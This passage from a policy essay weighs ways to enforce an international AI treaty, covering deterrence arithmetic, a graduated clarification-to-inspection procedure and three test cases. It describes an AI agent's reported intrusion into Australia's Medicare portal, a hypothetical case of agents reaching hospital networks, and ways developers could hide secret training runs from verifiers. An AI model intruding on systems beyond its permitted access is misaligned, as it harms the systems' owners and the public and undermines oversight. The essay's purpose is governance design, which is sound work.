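The first row may be the most surprising, because diplomats often assume that strict treaties discourage states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this assumption on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified a treaty, but monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference. Promises of assistance and dispute settlement procedures attracted more members.

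This is only moderately good news for an AI treaty. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, so their data may leave out the cases where enforcement was the obstacle. Inspectors at a data centre would also see more valuable secrets than most environmental inspectors do. The result for specific obligations is also worrying, because negotiators who want more members have a reason to write vague rules, and vague rules cause the innocent breaches that the managerial school describes.

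*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that penalties for members who break the rules seem more legitimate than penalties that force outsiders to join. An AI treaty that suspended a member's privileges after a breach might therefore win more support than one that cut off chip supplies to every country that didn't join.

States dislike accusing each other, even in gentle settings. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024) notes that states see a complaint by one government against another as more confrontational than other ways of opening a case. A committee can still be useful without such complaints. David Victor, who assessed the Montreal procedure after its first six years, found that its committee had played a central role in managing individual cases.

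The evidence about conduct leans towards enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a broad review of research on treaties, found that the exceptions were trade and finance treaties and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. The second exception may reflect a selection effect, because governments may add enforcement only when they already intend to comply. Downs and colleagues criticise the managerial school's evidence for the same kind of effect. The review also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through long legal processes, which managerialists could fairly claim as support.

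Domestic regulation is also relevant because the conduct at issue is usually a company's. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about American environmental law, concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, but he also wanted regulators to give companies more help and require them to disclose more. However, a national regulator can enter a factory under its own country's law, and B has no such power in A.

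Neither model can make a bad rule effective. Members of the whaling convention complied fully with its catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### A deterrence calculation

A review discourages deliberate breaches only if it catches enough of them and they lead to serious consequences. The following invented numbers illustrate how the detection rate and the severity of the consequences interact.

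Suppose a developer gains 1 from a breach that nobody detects and loses 4 from one that reviewers catch. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the developer gains (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4, or 1 − 5*p*, on average from a breach. This is zero when *p* is 20%, so a developer that cares only about gains and losses will comply if the chance of being caught is at least that high.

- An inspection finds 80% of the breaches it examines, but states are so reluctant to demand one that they do so only 5% of the time. The chance of being caught is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, which is far too low.
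- A committee finds only 30% of the breaches it examines, but it acts 90% of the time. The chance is 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%, which is enough.

The committee does better than the inspectors only if its finding harms the developer as much as theirs would. If the finding brings only bad publicity, so that the developer loses 1 instead of 4, a breach gains the developer 1 − 2*p* on average. The chance of a finding needed to deter a breach then rises to 50%, and the committee's 27% is too low.

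Either model could be repaired. States could demand inspections 25% of the time, which would raise the chance of being caught to 20%. Or they could connect the two procedures, so that every committee finding led to an inspection, and inspections confirmed 80% of the findings. A developer that cheated would then have a 73% chance of gaining 1, a 5.4% chance of losing 1 to bad publicity and a 21.6% chance of losing 4, for an average loss of about 0.19. The connection would have to be dependable, because if only half the findings led to an inspection, the developer would gain about 0.14 on average.

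The result also depends on how much a breach would gain. If a secret training run would give a lead over rivals worth 10, and the penalty for being caught were still 4, the required chance of detection would be 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%. A committee that found 30% of breaches would fall short of that figure, however often it met. The tariff model's lesson for AI is that a rule forbidding something very valuable needs far better detection, a much heavier penalty, or both.

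The example leaves out a good deal:

- It treats every breach as a choice. A developer that does not know what its agents are doing cannot weigh the odds, and would benefit more from better monitoring or outside advice.
- It ignores false alarms. If reviewers often punish innocent developers, compliance brings less reward and governments may leave the treaty.
- It uses one detection rate for every kind of breach. A committee that reads reports is good at spotting a missing report and poor at spotting a hidden data centre.
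- It assumes that the developer pays the penalty. If the treaty penalises A's government instead, the developer may keep most of the gain.
- It has only one round. A developer that expects to sell services for years may fear losing its customers' trust more than any official penalty.

The detection rates are the hardest part to estimate. Much of the theory of international institutions relies on their ability to supply information about compliance, but the political scientist Xinyuan Dai pointed out that scholars had made little effort to specify how institutions do this. Nobody yet has a record from which to calculate the rates for AI.

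### A graduated procedure

States could combine the models by starting with a question and allowing compulsion only if the answer fails. The deadlines and powers below draw on existing treaties and on changes that would suit AI:

1. **Clarification.** B sends the treaty's secretariat a question and explains its concern. A must order the developer to preserve the relevant records the same day, and has ten days to answer.
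2. **Joint inquiry.** If B is not satisfied, three experts from the standing roster take over, on the timetable suggested earlier for a training run: two days to choose them and three weeks to report. Both sides must give them the records they need.
3. **Inspection on demand.** If the experts could not get the evidence, or found a probable serious breach that continues, B can demand an inspection. It goes ahead unless a red-light vote, on the chemical treaty's terms, stops it within 12 hours, and A must admit the inspectors within five days.

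The whole sequence would take less than 39 days. If A missed a deadline, the case would move to the next step automatically. B could skip a step if harm was continuing or someone might destroy the evidence, but the council could later make B pay some of the cost if it had abused this right. Refusing to admit inspectors would itself be a breach.

Most of these ideas already exist. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* describes procedures that, like Montreal's, can move from assisting a state to suspending its treaty rights. Even the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has some gentler steps. When one member raises a concern about another, the council can order more documentation, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware.

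The best objection is that the Chemical Weapons Convention already offers a similar series of steps, and no state seems to have taken the last one. A government that dislikes making accusations will not become more willing to make one because the treaty gives it three opportunities. The experts should therefore be able to request the inspection themselves if A withholds evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency could in North Korea's case. States refused to give the test ban treaty's staff this power and might refuse it here too, but they would have less reason to because A would have had two chances to answer before the experts could act.

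A gradual approach also gives a cheat warning, because A could learn during clarification what B knows and help the developer hide the rest. The duty to preserve records reduces this danger only if reviewers can detect deletions, for example because the secretariat already holds a hash of each day's logs. B could also withhold some evidence until the experts meet. If B suspects deliberate concealment, it should probably skip the first step.

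The last step needs a consequence, or the procedure will fail like the committee whose finding carries a penalty of only 1. Members could agree in advance to stop buying the developer's agents until it corrects the fault and pays for a new test. B would then be backed by the threat of lost sales in every member's market. The treaty would also need a milder outcome for honest mistakes, such as technical help and a deadline for repairs, so that developers have a reason to answer the first question truthfully.

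### Three situations

Consensus-based review usually suits a past intrusion, because the harm is over, each side holds part of the evidence, and the developer may have made an honest mistake under an unclear rule. If such a treaty had existed in September 2026, Australia could have sent its question about the Medicare portal on the 15th, when it confirmed the security hole. The answer would have been due on 25 September and the experts' report by 18 October, about three weeks before the Australian government published the recommendations of its own review. The experts could have determined what Australia's server logs did not show, such as whether the agent was in training or under evaluation.

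Harsh treatment would be unwise in that case, because OpenAI had reported the intrusion itself and other developers would have been watching. Compulsion would be needed if the developer refused to produce its records or had deleted them after B's request. Even then, inspectors would do better to interview staff and examine backups than to count chips.

A planned large training run calls for consultation plus a power to pause the risky part. Inspectors would have no breach to find, because nobody has broken a rule yet, and the experts need the developer's help to understand its plans. If the developer had already given notice of its plans for agents with internet access, B could treat that notice as the answer to its first question and go straight to the joint inquiry. Choosing the experts and waiting for their report would take 23 days, during which the developer would have to delay only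 the agents' internet access.

The experts might find that the agents could reach hospital networks, and the developer could fix this by blocking the connections. Both sides would benefit, and the managerial school understands this kind of problem best. If the developer reconnected the agents early, however, it would have broken a clear order to save time. Further consultation would reward the delay, so B should be able to demand an inspection at once.

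A suspected secret run is almost the opposite case. If A is hiding a run that exceeds an agreed limit, it has no interest in a shared understanding of the facts, and a letter gives it time to move the work. The run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example reached its limit in 29 days, so it could finish before the full sequence did. B would have to skip to an inspection, which could begin within about six days of the request. B would also need to name a site, and unusual power use alone would be weak grounds, given the likely share of false alarms. Chip records and a whistleblower's account would support a much stronger request.

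Confrontational review suits this situation in principle but faces the greatest resistance in practice. If A is the United States or China, no one can force it to admit inspectors. The other power would have to impose most of the penalty, which it could do by no longer observing the limit itself. B could supply evidence, such as a record of chips passing through its ports, but could do little to deter A.

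Verification could also make secret runs less attractive by slowing them down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, for example, aiming to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times the length, the 29-day run would last about eight years. If investigators had a 2% chance of detecting it each month, their overall chance of detecting it would rise from about 2% to about 85%. Its results would also probably be out of date before it finished. But states would first have to monitor almost every large group of AI chips, which they cannot yet do.
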